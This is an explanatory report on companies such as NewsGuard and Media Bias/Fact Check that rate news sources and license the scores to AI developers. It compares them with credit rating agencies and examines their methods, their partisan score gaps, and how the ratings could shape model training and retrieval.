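# Governing the companies that rate information sources for AI models, with lessons from credit rating agencies

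## What trust data vendors do and why credit rating agencies are the comparison

A trust data vendor is an organisation that scores the reliability of information sources and supplies the scores to advertisers, search engines, AI developers and others. Its basic product is the source rating, a score or label for a whole outlet or website, not for a single article or claim. Several vendors started in the 2010s, with readers and advertisers as their customers. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York company NewsGuard (2023) began offering its ratings to AI developers as well, under the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data".

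Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower or security is to default, have sold investors a similar product for more than a century. Economists and legislators have studied the agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis in great detail, and governments have since tried several reforms. Anyone deciding how to govern source raters can learn from this record if the two industries are similar enough.

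### From a news source to a chatbot's answer

A vendor's analysts read some of what an outlet publishes, check who owns it and how it handles corrections, and give it a score. An AI developer licenses the scores, as a file or a live feed, and uses them to choose which text a model learns from or which web pages it may consult. Someone who then asks the chatbot a question usually can't tell whether a rating affected the answer. What a model "believes" is shorthand for what it states as fact and which sources it favours, both of which an observer can check.

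Developers build a chatbot in stages, and source ratings could be used at several of them. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text. The training software hides the next word (or fragment of a word) in a passage, the model guesses it, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but also many falsehoods. A developer with source ratings could leave out low-scoring sites at this stage or give high-scoring ones more weight. Changing a site's influence after pretraining would be expensive, because the finished model contains no clear record of what it learned from each site.

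A study by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, summarised in *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, found that text from government-linked organisations is widespread in training datasets and influences the answers of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models were more positive about the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese. The researchers worry that training "severs information and opinion from their source" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The study supports the vendors' premise that the mix of sources matters, but it does not show whether filtering by source ratings would remove this influence.

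The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples or judgments to shape how it answers. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare two answers and mark the better one. Examples could teach a model to rely on highly rated outlets and to treat claims from poorly rated ones with caution. NewsGuard offers its data for fine-tuning and for automatically checking answers after the model writes them.

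Retrieval works differently because it leaves the model itself unchanged. When a user asks a question, a search system finds relevant pages, software places extracts beside the question, and the model writes an answer from both, often with citations. If the developer removes a website from the list of permitted sources, answers can change within hours. That makes retrieval the easiest place to apply a source rating. NewsGuard (2026) used its ratings this way when it launched its own chatbot in June 2026, which answers only from about 12,000 sources that its analysts have rated as generally reliable. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, reported that by September it was available in France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom.

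Confirmed use by outside AI developers is narrower than the vendors' marketing suggests. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Washington Free Beacon that the only NewsGuard data AI companies license covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources (*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*).

### The main vendors

NewsGuard has courted AI developers more openly than its rivals. Steven Brill, a journalist and media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, founded it in 2018. By February 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Analysts judge each website on nine weighted criteria, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses who owns it. The points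 add up to a score from 0 to 100, which the company explains in a written report called a Nutrition Label. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists technology platforms, advertising companies, research institutions and AI providers among the scores' users.

NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers AI companies a wider package: ratings for training and retrieval, a constantly updated database of false claims, and "red-teaming", in which analysts try to provoke a chatbot into repeating falsehoods. Individual readers can buy the ratings too, through a browser extension that costs $4.95 a month. In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced an upgrade to the extension, which now adds a score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites, such as 15 out of 100 for the Russian state news agency TASS. The extension doesn't change the chatbot's answer. Although the announcement said that the scores "now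 appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses", it was not describing a deal with OpenAI or Google.

Media Bias/Fact Check is a smaller operation with more than 11,000 ratings. Dave Van Zandt founded it in 2015 and still makes the final editorial decision on the ratings, with help from researchers, volunteers and paid contractors. It rates political bias, factual reporting and credibility, and its *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven* rules out using AI to make those judgments. Readers see the ratings for free. Companies pay for an interface that lets their software query the database, at a price that depends on use and volume. *MBFC’s Data API* lists AI tools and search among the products the interface is meant for.

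Ad Fontes Media, founded by Vanessa Otero, also rates both bias and reliability. Its analysts work in groups of three, with one each from the political left, right and centre. They had scored 70,000 pieces of content by the time the company introduced AI models that score new articles automatically. Its main market is advertising. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Index Exchange, a marketplace for online advertising space, that lets buyers use its scores for individual articles when they bid (Ad Fontes Media, 2026). These scores are more specific than the company's source ratings, which it builds from them.

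The Global Disinformation Index is a non-profit, founded in 2018, that tries to cut off advertising money from disinformation. It once described its core output as a "Dynamic Exclusion List", and named advertisers, advertising-technology firms, and search and social media companies among those it served. It is unclear how much rating it still does. Its *Report September 2025* (2025), a filing under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, still described it as a provider of risk ratings for the world's news sites. The summary of its *Report March 2026* (2026) omits that description and instead describes studies of Germany and Canada.

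Unlike the other vendors, the Journalism Trust Initiative certifies an outlet's processes and does not score its content. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation based in Paris, started it and brought together 130 experts to draft a standard, which they completed in 2019. An outlet answers a questionnaire of 130 criteria on matters such as ownership, editorial independence and corrections, and can publish its answers. To get a certificate, which lasts two years, it hires an independent audit firm to check them. The scheme does not judge individual stories or political viewpoints, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ*, so a certified outlet can still get a story badly wrong. More than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries take part, but only some 900 have published their answers, and fewer have gone on to an audit. The Journalism Trust Initiative reports that Microsoft's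 search engine, Bing, uses its signal.

### What a credit rating agency does

Companies and governments often borrow by selling bonds, which are promises to pay interest and return the money on a fixed date. A borrower that breaks the promise is in default. Few investors have time to study the accounts of every borrower whose bonds they might buy, so credit rating agencies do it for them and give each borrower a grade. S&P and Fitch, two of the three largest agencies, use a scale that runs from AAA, for the borrowers least likely to default, down to D, for those that already have. Moody's, the third, uses slightly different letters. The agencies use grades to rank borrowers and don't promise that a grade matches a particular probability of default, but they do publish how often borrowers in each grade have defaulted.

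In the United States, a credit rating agency can register as a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC introduced the term in 1975, in a rule that let brokers hold less capital in reserve against bonds that an NRSRO had rated highly. Other regulators adopted the same approach, and a private company's opinion came to carry legal weight. Regulatory reliance is the general term for a law, rule or public contract attaching consequences to a private rating.

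Congress created the current registration system in 2006. An NRSRO must publish statistics on its performance, disclose its conflicts of interest and submit to SEC inspection. The same statute forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them, so registration doesn't guarantee that the ratings are good. US law has no equivalent status for companies that rate news sources.

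Credit rating agencies can charge either the company selling the bond (issuer-pays) or the investors who rely on the ratings (user-pays). John Moody sold his first ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909, in a printed manual, and the big agencies switched to charging issuers only around 1970. Issuer-pays lets everyone see the ratings for free, but it also invites rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a view and buys or publishes only the most favourable. Rating shopping features prominently in accounts of what went wrong before 2008. User-pays removes the issuer's leverage, but investors can easily pass ratings on to people who have not paid for them.

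### Where the comparison holds

Trust data vendors and credit rating agencies both condense a judgment into a rating that many users adopt without checking. Customers pay for this because they can't assess everything themselves, and a customer with time to check the ratings properly would have little need to buy them. According to NewsGuard's complaint, an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, more than any advertiser can look at. An investment fund with thousands of bonds is in much the same position, and a developer assembling pretraining text from millions of websites has even more to check.

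If one analyst misjudges an outlet, every customer that automatically applies the score repeats the mistake, and the customers may appear to have reached the same view independently. Correlated error is when several raters or models tend to make the same mistake because they share data or methods. Investors experienced it when they all held bonds that the same agencies had overrated.

Ratings also affect those being rated. A downgrade raises a borrower's interest costs, and a poor source rating can cost an outlet advertising, so both have reason to study the criteria and adapt. For decades, bond issuers have been able to either make real improvements or just learn to meet the criteria. News outlets have the same options. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts, though presumably some of those changes are real improvements and others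 only satisfy the criteria.

The AI case looks more worrying than the financial one in one respect. An investor can normally see a bond's grade and decide to ignore it, but if a developer has used ratings to filter a chatbot's training text, the chatbot's users don't see the scores or which outlets were left out.

### Where the comparison weakens

Credit ratings can be checked against defaults, which anyone can observe. If seventy of a thousand bonds with the same grade default within five years, critics can compare that rate with the rates for other grades and judge whether the agency's ranking was accurate. No single event shows that an information source is unreliable. An individual claim can be shown to be false, but someone must still decide which articles to read, which errors are serious, and how many are too many. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges this by declining to present its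 ratings as "unquestionable scientific ground truth".

The evidence can also be missing for reasons unrelated to an outlet's honesty. NewsGuard treats a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski acknowledged that *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, may publish falsehoods that nobody outside China can disprove. He was speaking to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates and that is critical of the company. He defended the rule as better than guessing, which seems right. But under this rule, a government that can suppress evidence can protect its own press's score, and there may never be an event like a default to expose the error.

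Another difference from credit rating agencies is that most rated outlets do not pay their rater. NewsGuard does not charge publishers for a rating, and Media Bias/Fact Check is funded by donations, advertising, memberships and data licences. So the central complaint against credit rating agencies, that they inflate the ratings of clients who pay them, does not directly apply. Some outlets do pay to be assessed. Outlets pay for their own Journalism Trust Initiative audits, though the fee goes to the audit firm. AllSides, an American company that rates political bias, sells audits to outlets that want its certificate of balance, and requires them to pay before they learn whether they qualify. Vendors funded by their users may still be tempted to please those users.

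The last difference is legal and political. Rating the press raises free-speech questions more directly than rating bonds does. Credit rating agencies have argued in court, with mixed results, that their grades are protected opinion, but a bond grade is essentially a forecast about repayment, while a source rating is speech about other people's speech. In 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed a defamation suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning website with a low score, and held that NewsGuard's ratings of it were protected editorial opinion. NewsGuard now relies on the same constitutional protection against the FTC, which it accuses of punishing it for its views. Its critics see NewsGuard itself as the threat to speech, because a private company's scores can keep people from seeing an outlet. A registration system like the one for NRSROs would be drawn into this dispute, because a government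 agency would decide who is qualified to judge the press that reports on it.

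## How a source rating is made and how well it measures reliability

NewsGuard publishes its criteria and the points each one carries, so an outsider can infer some of the judgments behind a score. This is useful because two outlets can get nearly the same score for very different reasons.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, in the version of April 2026, divides 100 points as follows:

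| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Little or no false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Regular, visible corrections | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labelling of advertising | 7.5 |
| Disclosure of who is in charge | 5 |
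| Names and details of authors | 5 |

NewsGuard groups the first five criteria, worth 75 points, under credibility and the other four, worth 25, under transparency. An outlet gets all of a criterion's points or none. The company concedes this makes some scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. An outlet also gets the points for a criterion that doesn't apply to it, such as the one on advertising if it carries no ads. Satire sites and platforms for users' own posts get a written description but no score.

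A NewsGuard analyst, who is a trained journalist, reads the site, looks into its ownership and finances, and drafts a "Nutrition Label" with a verdict on each criterion. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment and includes any reply in the label. At least one senior editor and both of NewsGuard's chief executives review the label before publication. Analysts revisit the site periodically and change its score if its practices have changed. NewsGuard treats sites that score 60 or above as credible to some degree. It advises readers to "Proceed with Caution" for scores from 40 to 59 and to "Proceed with Maximum Caution" for scores below 40.

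Some criteria require almost no judgment. To pass the corrections criterion, an established site must normally have published at least one correction in the past year; a written corrections policy is not enough. A site that withholds its authors' names loses 5 points even if they could face reprisals. NewsGuard calls this a weakness in its system, since an excellent outlet in a dangerous country gets 95 rather than 100.

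The most heavily weighted criteria rely much more on judgment, and they overlap. NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason for failing the second, so a site that publishes a lot of falsehoods can lose 40 points at once. Verdicts on false content and deceptive headlines also have a correlation of 0.9, according to a summary of *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* on media researcher Fabio Giglietto's website. The nine criteria therefore provide fewer than nine independent pieces of information.

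Two sites can get similar NewsGuard scores for different failings. The Washington Free Beacon scored 80. It lost 7.5 points because it named its owner only on its terms-of-service page, and 12.5 because it did not disclose to readers that its coverage advanced a conservative perspective. It passed the criteria on false content, responsible reporting, corrections and headlines. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78. If it also failed the one on responsible reporting, it would score 60, and NewsGuard would still label it "Credible with Exceptions".

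So the total mixes accuracy with transparency, and someone who sees only the total can't separate them. Combining them is defensible for a reader deciding how far to trust an unfamiliar site, because a hidden owner is a reason for caution. It makes less sense for an AI developer who wants to keep falsehoods out of a model. The developer would do better to use the verdicts on individual criteria, which are also in NewsGuard's database.

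### China Daily and Newsmax

The Free Beacon also publicised a comparison more awkward for NewsGuard, which gave the state-owned *China Daily* 44.5 points and Newsmax, a conservative American cable channel and website, 20.

Two of the nine verdicts on each outlet can be worked out from its total score. Every weight is a multiple of 2.5 except the 22 points for the criterion on false content and the 18 for the one on responsible reporting. An outlet that scores 44.5 must therefore have passed the first and failed the second, while one that scores 20 must have failed both. The pass-or-fail judgment on false content accounts for 22 points of the 24.5-point gap, and the other seven criteria account for just 2.5. Had *China Daily* failed the false-content criterion too, it would have scored 22.5, and probably few people would have noticed.

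In its label for *China Daily*, NewsGuard says the paper has published misleading and unsubstantiated content, including denials of considerable evidence of human rights violations against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But Skibinski told the Free Beacon that the paper did not publish false or egregiously misleading claims often enough to fail. He said Newsmax had published enough of them to fail. NewsGuard's label for Newsmax cites claims about health, US politics and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The published criteria do not specify how many false claims are too many.

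NewsGuard defends itself by citing its rule that a claim counts as false only if available evidence contradicts it. Critics object that this rule rewards states for suppressing evidence. Gene Hamilton, the president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, argues that NewsGuard shouldn't rate Chinese outlets at all, because there is "no measuring stick" for them. He has a point, since giving no rating is less misleading than giving a score that partly measures censorship. But a filter that blocks only low-scoring sites would let unrated ones through.

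The rule about evidence doesn't fully explain the verdict. On Xinjiang, NewsGuard itself says that considerable evidence exists. Its criteria also allow it to fail a government-owned outlet for uncritically quoting its owner's false claims, especially if the outlet has no effective charter protecting its independence. State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026) describes the paper as an institution directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee, with a president appointed through the party's personnel system. The paper seems to fit the rule on government-owned outlets as well as any outlet could. But NewsGuard says that it fails such outlets only "in some cases", and it evidently did not apply the rule to *China Daily*.

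The effect of the gap depends on how a developer uses the scores. A filter that requires 60 points excludes both outlets. If the developer instead weighted each source in proportion to its score, *China Daily* would count more than twice as much as Newsmax.

### Three other methods

Media Bias/Fact Check's *China Daily* rates the newspaper more harshly than NewsGuard does. It rates the paper's factual reporting as mixed and its credibility as low, on the grounds that the paper promotes state propaganda. The difference comes partly from Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, which deducts points from outlets in countries with little press freedom and so treats censorship as a reason for distrust even if nobody can disprove a particular article.

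Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. They score factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), with 40% of the weight on failed fact checks, 25% on sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness. The fact checks come mainly from outside organisations, and only uncorrected failures from the past five years count. An outlet with ten failures gets the worst mark whether it publishes ten articles a day or a thousand, which presumably hurts large outlets that fact-checkers watch closely.

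The credibility rating comes from a separate calculation. An outlet can earn up to 4 points for factual reporting, 3 for lack of political bias, 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years, before any deduction for press freedom. A total of 6 or more means high credibility. A centrist outlet with a mixed factual record, high traffic and a long history gets 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is high. An outlet with a high factual record, a clear left or right bias, little traffic and a short history gets 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, which is medium. There may be few outlets like these, but a developer who wants accuracy should use the factual rating and ignore the credibility rating.

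Ad Fontes Media bases its rating of a source on scores for individual articles. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how three analysts with differing politics read the same article and each score it from 0 to 64 for reliability and from −42 (left) to +42 (right) for bias. If the three scores fall within eight points of each other, the company averages them. If they don't, the analysts discuss the article and may revise their scores, and a second panel takes over if they still can't agree. A website needs at least 15 rated articles for a full rating, and staff choose prominent ones because these shape what most readers see.

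When the company combines article scores into an outlet's score, it gives much more weight to articles that score below 24 for reliability, because it reasons that an outlet with even 5% fabricated content is highly unreliable. That seems sensible, but the exact formula is secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the outlet's score from the article scores. Otero and colleagues report a standard deviation of about three points between analysts, which is close agreement on a 64-point scale, although analysts trained with the same manual can also make the same mistakes.

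The Journalism Trust Initiative assesses how an outlet is run. Its standard, published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) as *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), has one part on identity and transparency and another on professionalism and accountability. The second part covers matters such as editorial guidelines, complaints and corrections. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an auditor can tell which answers decide the result. It lets an outlet withhold a name or address for safety reasons if the outlet explains why, whereas NewsGuard would deduct points for anonymous authors. People from the BBC, Agence France-Presse, NewsGuard and the Russian state broadcaster RT took part in the drafting. Such different organisations can more easily agree on what an outlet should disclose than on which of its stories are true.

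### Whether raters agree

Source ratings have no equivalent of a default record to check them against, so researchers have mostly tested whether raters agree. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They collected six sets of ratings covering 11,520 websites, including 8,178 from NewsGuard, 3,216 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 283 from Ad Fontes. They put each set on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each pair on the sites they shared, finding correlations from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also derived a single underlying score from the ratings, leaving out NewsGuard's for licensing reasons and using software to estimate missing values. This score captured 68% of the variation in the completed data.

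This is good evidence that the raters measure something in common, but the six sets are not all independent of one another. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low for credibility. Another set, from Lasser and colleagues' *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), combines lists from several fact-checking and journalism organisations, including Media Bias/Fact Check. Easy cases also raise the correlations, because any competent rater will put Reuters above Infowars, an American conspiracy site.

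Raters agree less about partisan sites that do some real reporting. Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. The scales differ, so a gap between two scores doesn't always mean a disagreement. But the two companies ranked Common Dreams well above Newsmax, while the fact-checkers ranked it below. A developer's choice of vendor will matter most for sites like this.

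NewsGuard's line between credible and unreliable is 60 out of 100. Lin and colleagues found that 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated fall below 0.60 on the common scale, but only 29% of the sites Ad Fontes rated do. This is partly because the fact-checkers' list deliberately included many hoax and hyperpartisan sites. Even so, a developer who switches vendors and keeps the same cut-off could end up blocking a very different set of outlets.

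Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance resemble source ratings in that there is no event like a default to check them against. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG raters and found correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation above 0.9. Correlations between source ratings overlap with the ESG range and the highest exceed it, though the easy cases make an exact comparison unreliable.

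Berg and colleagues also found that differences in how ESG raters measured the same attribute explained 56% of their disagreement, differences in which attributes they included explained 38%, and differences in weights explained 6%. If source ratings are similar, publishing the weights, as NewsGuard does, is less informative than it looks. More would depend on how an analyst decides that a site has published "significant" falsehoods. The study also found a halo effect, in which a rater with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it higher in individual categories. A similar effect could partly explain why NewsGuard's verdicts on false content and headlines match so closely, though sites that publish false stories probably do write false headlines.

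Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, because they may share the same mistake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all the raters would remain in their combined score. A stronger test would be to take random articles from outlets with different scores, remove the outlets' names, and have fact-checkers of mixed politics judge them. The share of false articles in each score band would be the closest equivalent to a credit rating's default rate. This test would miss falsehoods that nobody can check, and it would cover only the accuracy part of the score, though that is the part AI developers should care about most.

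### Stability and coverage

Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined how NewsGuard's database had changed over time in nine countries. They found that ratings and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, particularly in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. According to the summary on Giglietto's website, analysts reviewed a site every 249 days on average, but its score changed only about every 570 days. The average score fell from 71.8 in 2019 to 63.6 in 2024, mainly because NewsGuard kept adding low-scoring sites.

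Stable scores are convenient for users but don't prove that the original judgments were right. The evidence on coverage is more reassuring. The researchers manually checked news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany and found that NewsGuard missed almost none with substantial traffic, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), an announcement from the Vienna institute where several of them work. The sites it missed did not lean systematically to one political side.

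The researchers repeated an earlier analysis of links that politicians had shared, using versions of the database from different dates. The results hardly changed between versions when they used the full 0-to-100 scale, but differed widely when they sorted sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy at 60 points. For the German party AfD, the share of untrustworthy links roughly doubled in the 2024 version, almost entirely because the mass-market newspaper *Bild* had fallen below 60. A training filter with the same cut-off would have dropped or admitted all of *Bild* after a change of a few points.

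In conference slides titled *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), the same researchers called NewsGuard the most comprehensive list of source ratings, but added that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it". Outsiders can read the criteria and the labels but can't repeat the judgments that led from one to the other.

### Why right-leaning outlets score lower

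Right-leaning sites in NewsGuard's database score 26.4 on average and left-leaning sites score 60.6, according to the summary of Lühring and colleagues' study. Only a third of sites have a political label, and most of those are American. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has reported a gap of 27 points, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by another conservative organisation. So both sides of the dispute accept that the gap is large but disagree about its cause.

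Critics blame the raters' politics. The Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who donated to Republicans. The two founders are more evenly split, with Crovitz a Republican and Brill a left-leaning independent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This company rates news sites’ credibility. The right wants it stopped*. The donations are a reason to look for bias, but they don't show that bias affected any score, and advisers don't necessarily rate anything.

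In its legal complaint against the FTC, NewsGuard answers that Fox News outscores MSNBC, its left-leaning rival, and that the conservative *Daily Caller* outscores the liberal *Daily Kos*. The far-left World Socialist Web Site scored only 7.5 and also complained of political prejudice. These examples show that NewsGuard doesn't simply mark down every conservative outlet, but they can't rule out a moderate bias, because anyone can pick pairs that suit their argument.

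Lühring told the Complexity Science Hub that bias was unlikely and that the American media system is "flooded with right-wing sources" that tend not to follow professional editorial practices. Small partisan sites often don't disclose their owners or publish corrections, so they lose points on criteria that leave little room for political judgment. Left-leaning sources also score nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones in Germany and Austria. This counts against explanations based purely on US party politics, although the same company produced all the scores.

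The institute's announcement also cites research showing that misinformation spreads mainly in right-wing circles. This support is weaker than it appears, because some of the research uses source ratings to identify misinformation. Lasser and colleagues, for example, used NewsGuard's scores to judge the links that politicians shared. They checked the results against their separate collection of lists, but those lists also consist of expert ratings.

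Other raters find a similar pattern. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counted 1,231 right-leaning outlets with low credibility in July 2026 and 527 left-leaning ones, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. It attributes this to the number of right-leaning sites that users submit and to networks of more than a thousand sites that imitate local newspapers. Its totals roughly fit this explanation. It lists 2,153 outlets with a strong right bias and 939 with a strong left bias, also 2.3 to 1, so it doesn't seem to give strongly right-leaning outlets low credibility ratings at a much higher rate than strongly left-leaning ones. The comparison is rough because the low-credibility counts include outlets with only a slight lean. A larger number of right-leaning sites also can't by itself explain NewsGuard's gap, which is a difference between averages. That gap requires right-leaning sites to be worse on average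 or raters to judge them more harshly.

Ad Fontes's mixed panels offer the best available check on whether raters judge right-leaning outlets more harshly, since every article gets a right-leaning reader. In Lin and colleagues' data, those panels gave Newsmax 0.49, Breitbart 0.51, Fox News 0.61 and the *New York Times* 0.81. NewsGuard ranked the last three in the same order, giving Breitbart 0.50, Fox News 0.57 and the *Times* 1.00. Left-leaning staff alone can't easily explain that shared order. NewsGuard scores the *Times* noticeably higher than Ad Fontes does, possibly because NewsGuard gives full marks for meeting basic standards, while Ad Fontes also marks down opinion and slant.

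Most of the gap therefore probably reflects real differences in practice, above all among small partisan sites. Bias could still enter through criteria such as the handling of news and opinion, on which the Free Beacon lost 12.5 points. An analyst has to notice a slant before penalising an outlet for not disclosing it, and people notice slant more easily when they disagree with it. A systematic error on that criterion could change an outlet's score by 12.5 points, which is enough to take a score of 70 below the threshold of 60 but far less than the average gap of 34 points.

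## How ratings enter model training and retrieval

A developer can apply source ratings to pretraining text, fine-tuning, the pages a chatbot retrieves, or an answer the model has already written. Ratings applied earlier can change more of the model's behaviour, and their effect is harder to measure or reverse.

### Filtering or weighting pretraining text

Developers who collect text from the web usually keep the address of each page. They can match those addresses against a list of rated sites and drop every page from a site rated below some cut-off. A gentler option is weighting, in which the model trains more often on pages from higher-rated sites.

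Weighting may achieve little if low-scoring outlets publish the most. Suppose outlet A scores 100 and supplies one million words, while outlet B scores 20 and supplies ten million. If the developer weights each word by its outlet's score, A counts as one million words and B as two million, so B still has twice the influence. State media often have this advantage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, says in a submission to the FTC (*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, 2026) that state outlets feature heavily in AI answers because they publish a lot, have no paywalls and share their articles with outlets in developing countries.

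Filters have another weakness, which is that they check a page's address and not its content. If an outlet with a decent score reprints a state agency's article under one of those sharing deals, the filter keeps the article.

Most websites also have no rating. NewsGuard rates 38,742 sources, a tiny fraction of the sites in a large pretraining collection. A developer that dropped all unrated sites would discard most of the text, including much that has nothing to do with news, but keeping them would let obscure propaganda sites through.

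Source ratings are probably sparsest in the languages where the known effect of state media on models is largest. FDD cites a study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026, as evidence that models give more favourable coverage to countries with little press freedom. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that this bias is strongest when models write in those countries' languages. NewsGuard built its ratings around nine countries where most people read news in English, French, German or Italian, so its scores probably cover little Chinese-language text.

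There is little public evidence on how much filtering by source rating would help. McCoole (2023), in *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data*, argues on NewsGuard's behalf that "not all training-data tokens are equal" (tokens are words or fragments of words). She cites praise for Microsoft's chatbot but no experiment comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Developers may already favour established outlets without a vendor's help. Executives at the publisher Ziff Davis concluded that leading AI companies rely on premium publishers more than they admit, according to Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024). Publishers want to show this because it strengthens their copyright claims. If it is true, filtering by a vendor's scores would improve the data less.

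Filtering also can't add good text that publishers withhold. In NewsGuard's chatbot announcement, the head of the fact-checking site Snopes said the site had restricted most AI chatbots from scraping its content.

### Labelling training text by source

Instead of deleting text, a developer can put a short label, such as the site's name or score, at the top of each document before training. The model then learns which kinds of text follow which labels. When someone asks a question, the software can add the label of a highly rated source, which should make the model's answer more like the training text with that label.

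Labelling the training text keeps the information about where a claim came from, which Waight's team worry that ordinary training destroys. The model can also still learn what false stories look like, which it must know to recognise them. But highly rated outlets tend to write in a formal style, so the model may link a "reliable" label to that style instead of to accuracy, and the label could then produce falsehoods that read like good journalism. Labels with site names are more flexible than labels with scores, because the developer can change which names to ask for when a vendor revises its ratings.

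Models form associations with outlets even without labels, presumably because so much text discusses the outlets. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured this in models that can read images. They made screenshots of six articles on uncontroversial topics, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the model whether this was a credible news source. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, the average log-odds of "yes" against "no" were +6.32 under the name of the *New York Times* and −4.59 under that of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, equivalent to probabilities of 99.8% and 1% for "yes".

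The model's ranking of the eight outlets in the test had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few outlets (the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00), and the model made clear errors. For example, it ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the *Mirror* higher.

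Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and suspicious-looking versions of the same facts. When attributed to a high-credibility outlet, the suspicious version still scored +1.58, or about an 83% chance of "yes". By their measure, the outlet's identity counted about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the article. A named author or an appeal to authority in the text did not have this effect. Across seven models, larger ones generally showed a stronger association.

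Trusting a good newspaper's name is usually sensible, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. But a model that already gives names this much weight may not need a vendor's rating to treat Reuters as reliable. It may benefit more from help with outlets that barely appear in its training data, and from training to evaluate the evidence.

### Fine-tuning on judgments about sources

In fine-tuning, developers can use ratings to decide which of two answers is better. Suppose one answer about a vaccine relies on a hospital's website and the other on a site known for health hoaxes. A person or grading program with access to the ratings picks the answer that relies on the hospital's site, and training makes similar answers more likely. After thousands of comparisons, the model should apply the same preference to questions and sources that were not in them.

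In *Can journalists teach AI to tell the truth?* (Smith, 2023), an OpenAI safety engineer said that people had trained the company's models by rating how convincing and accurate answers sounded, and that these raters could reward a wrong answer if they didn't know enough to spot the error. He said OpenAI was considering better tools for checking accuracy, and he saw NewsGuard's ratings as a step towards systems that check the facts themselves.

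If the preferred answer nearly always cites a highly rated outlet, the model may learn to add such a citation whether or not the article supports the claim. Such fine-tuning could also strengthen the deference to names that Liao and Cao measured. A careful developer would include cases where the famous outlet is wrong and the obscure one is right, and reward the model for following the evidence. But a list of source ratings doesn't contain such cases, so someone would have to find them by checking individual stories.

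Fine-tuned preferences also go out of date. If a vendor raises an outlet's score after the outlet starts publishing corrections, the model will still treat the outlet as unreliable until the developer retrains it.

### Filtering or reordering retrieved pages

A search system normally ranks pages by how well they match the question, so a page full of falsehoods can rank highly. A developer can filter out pages from low-scoring sites before the model sees them, or rerank pages by combining each one's relevance with a score for its source and give the model the top few. Reranking is safer when the only page that answers a question comes from a poorly rated or unrated site. Filtering also fails on questions about propaganda itself, such as what RT said yesterday, because the model needs pages from RT to answer them.

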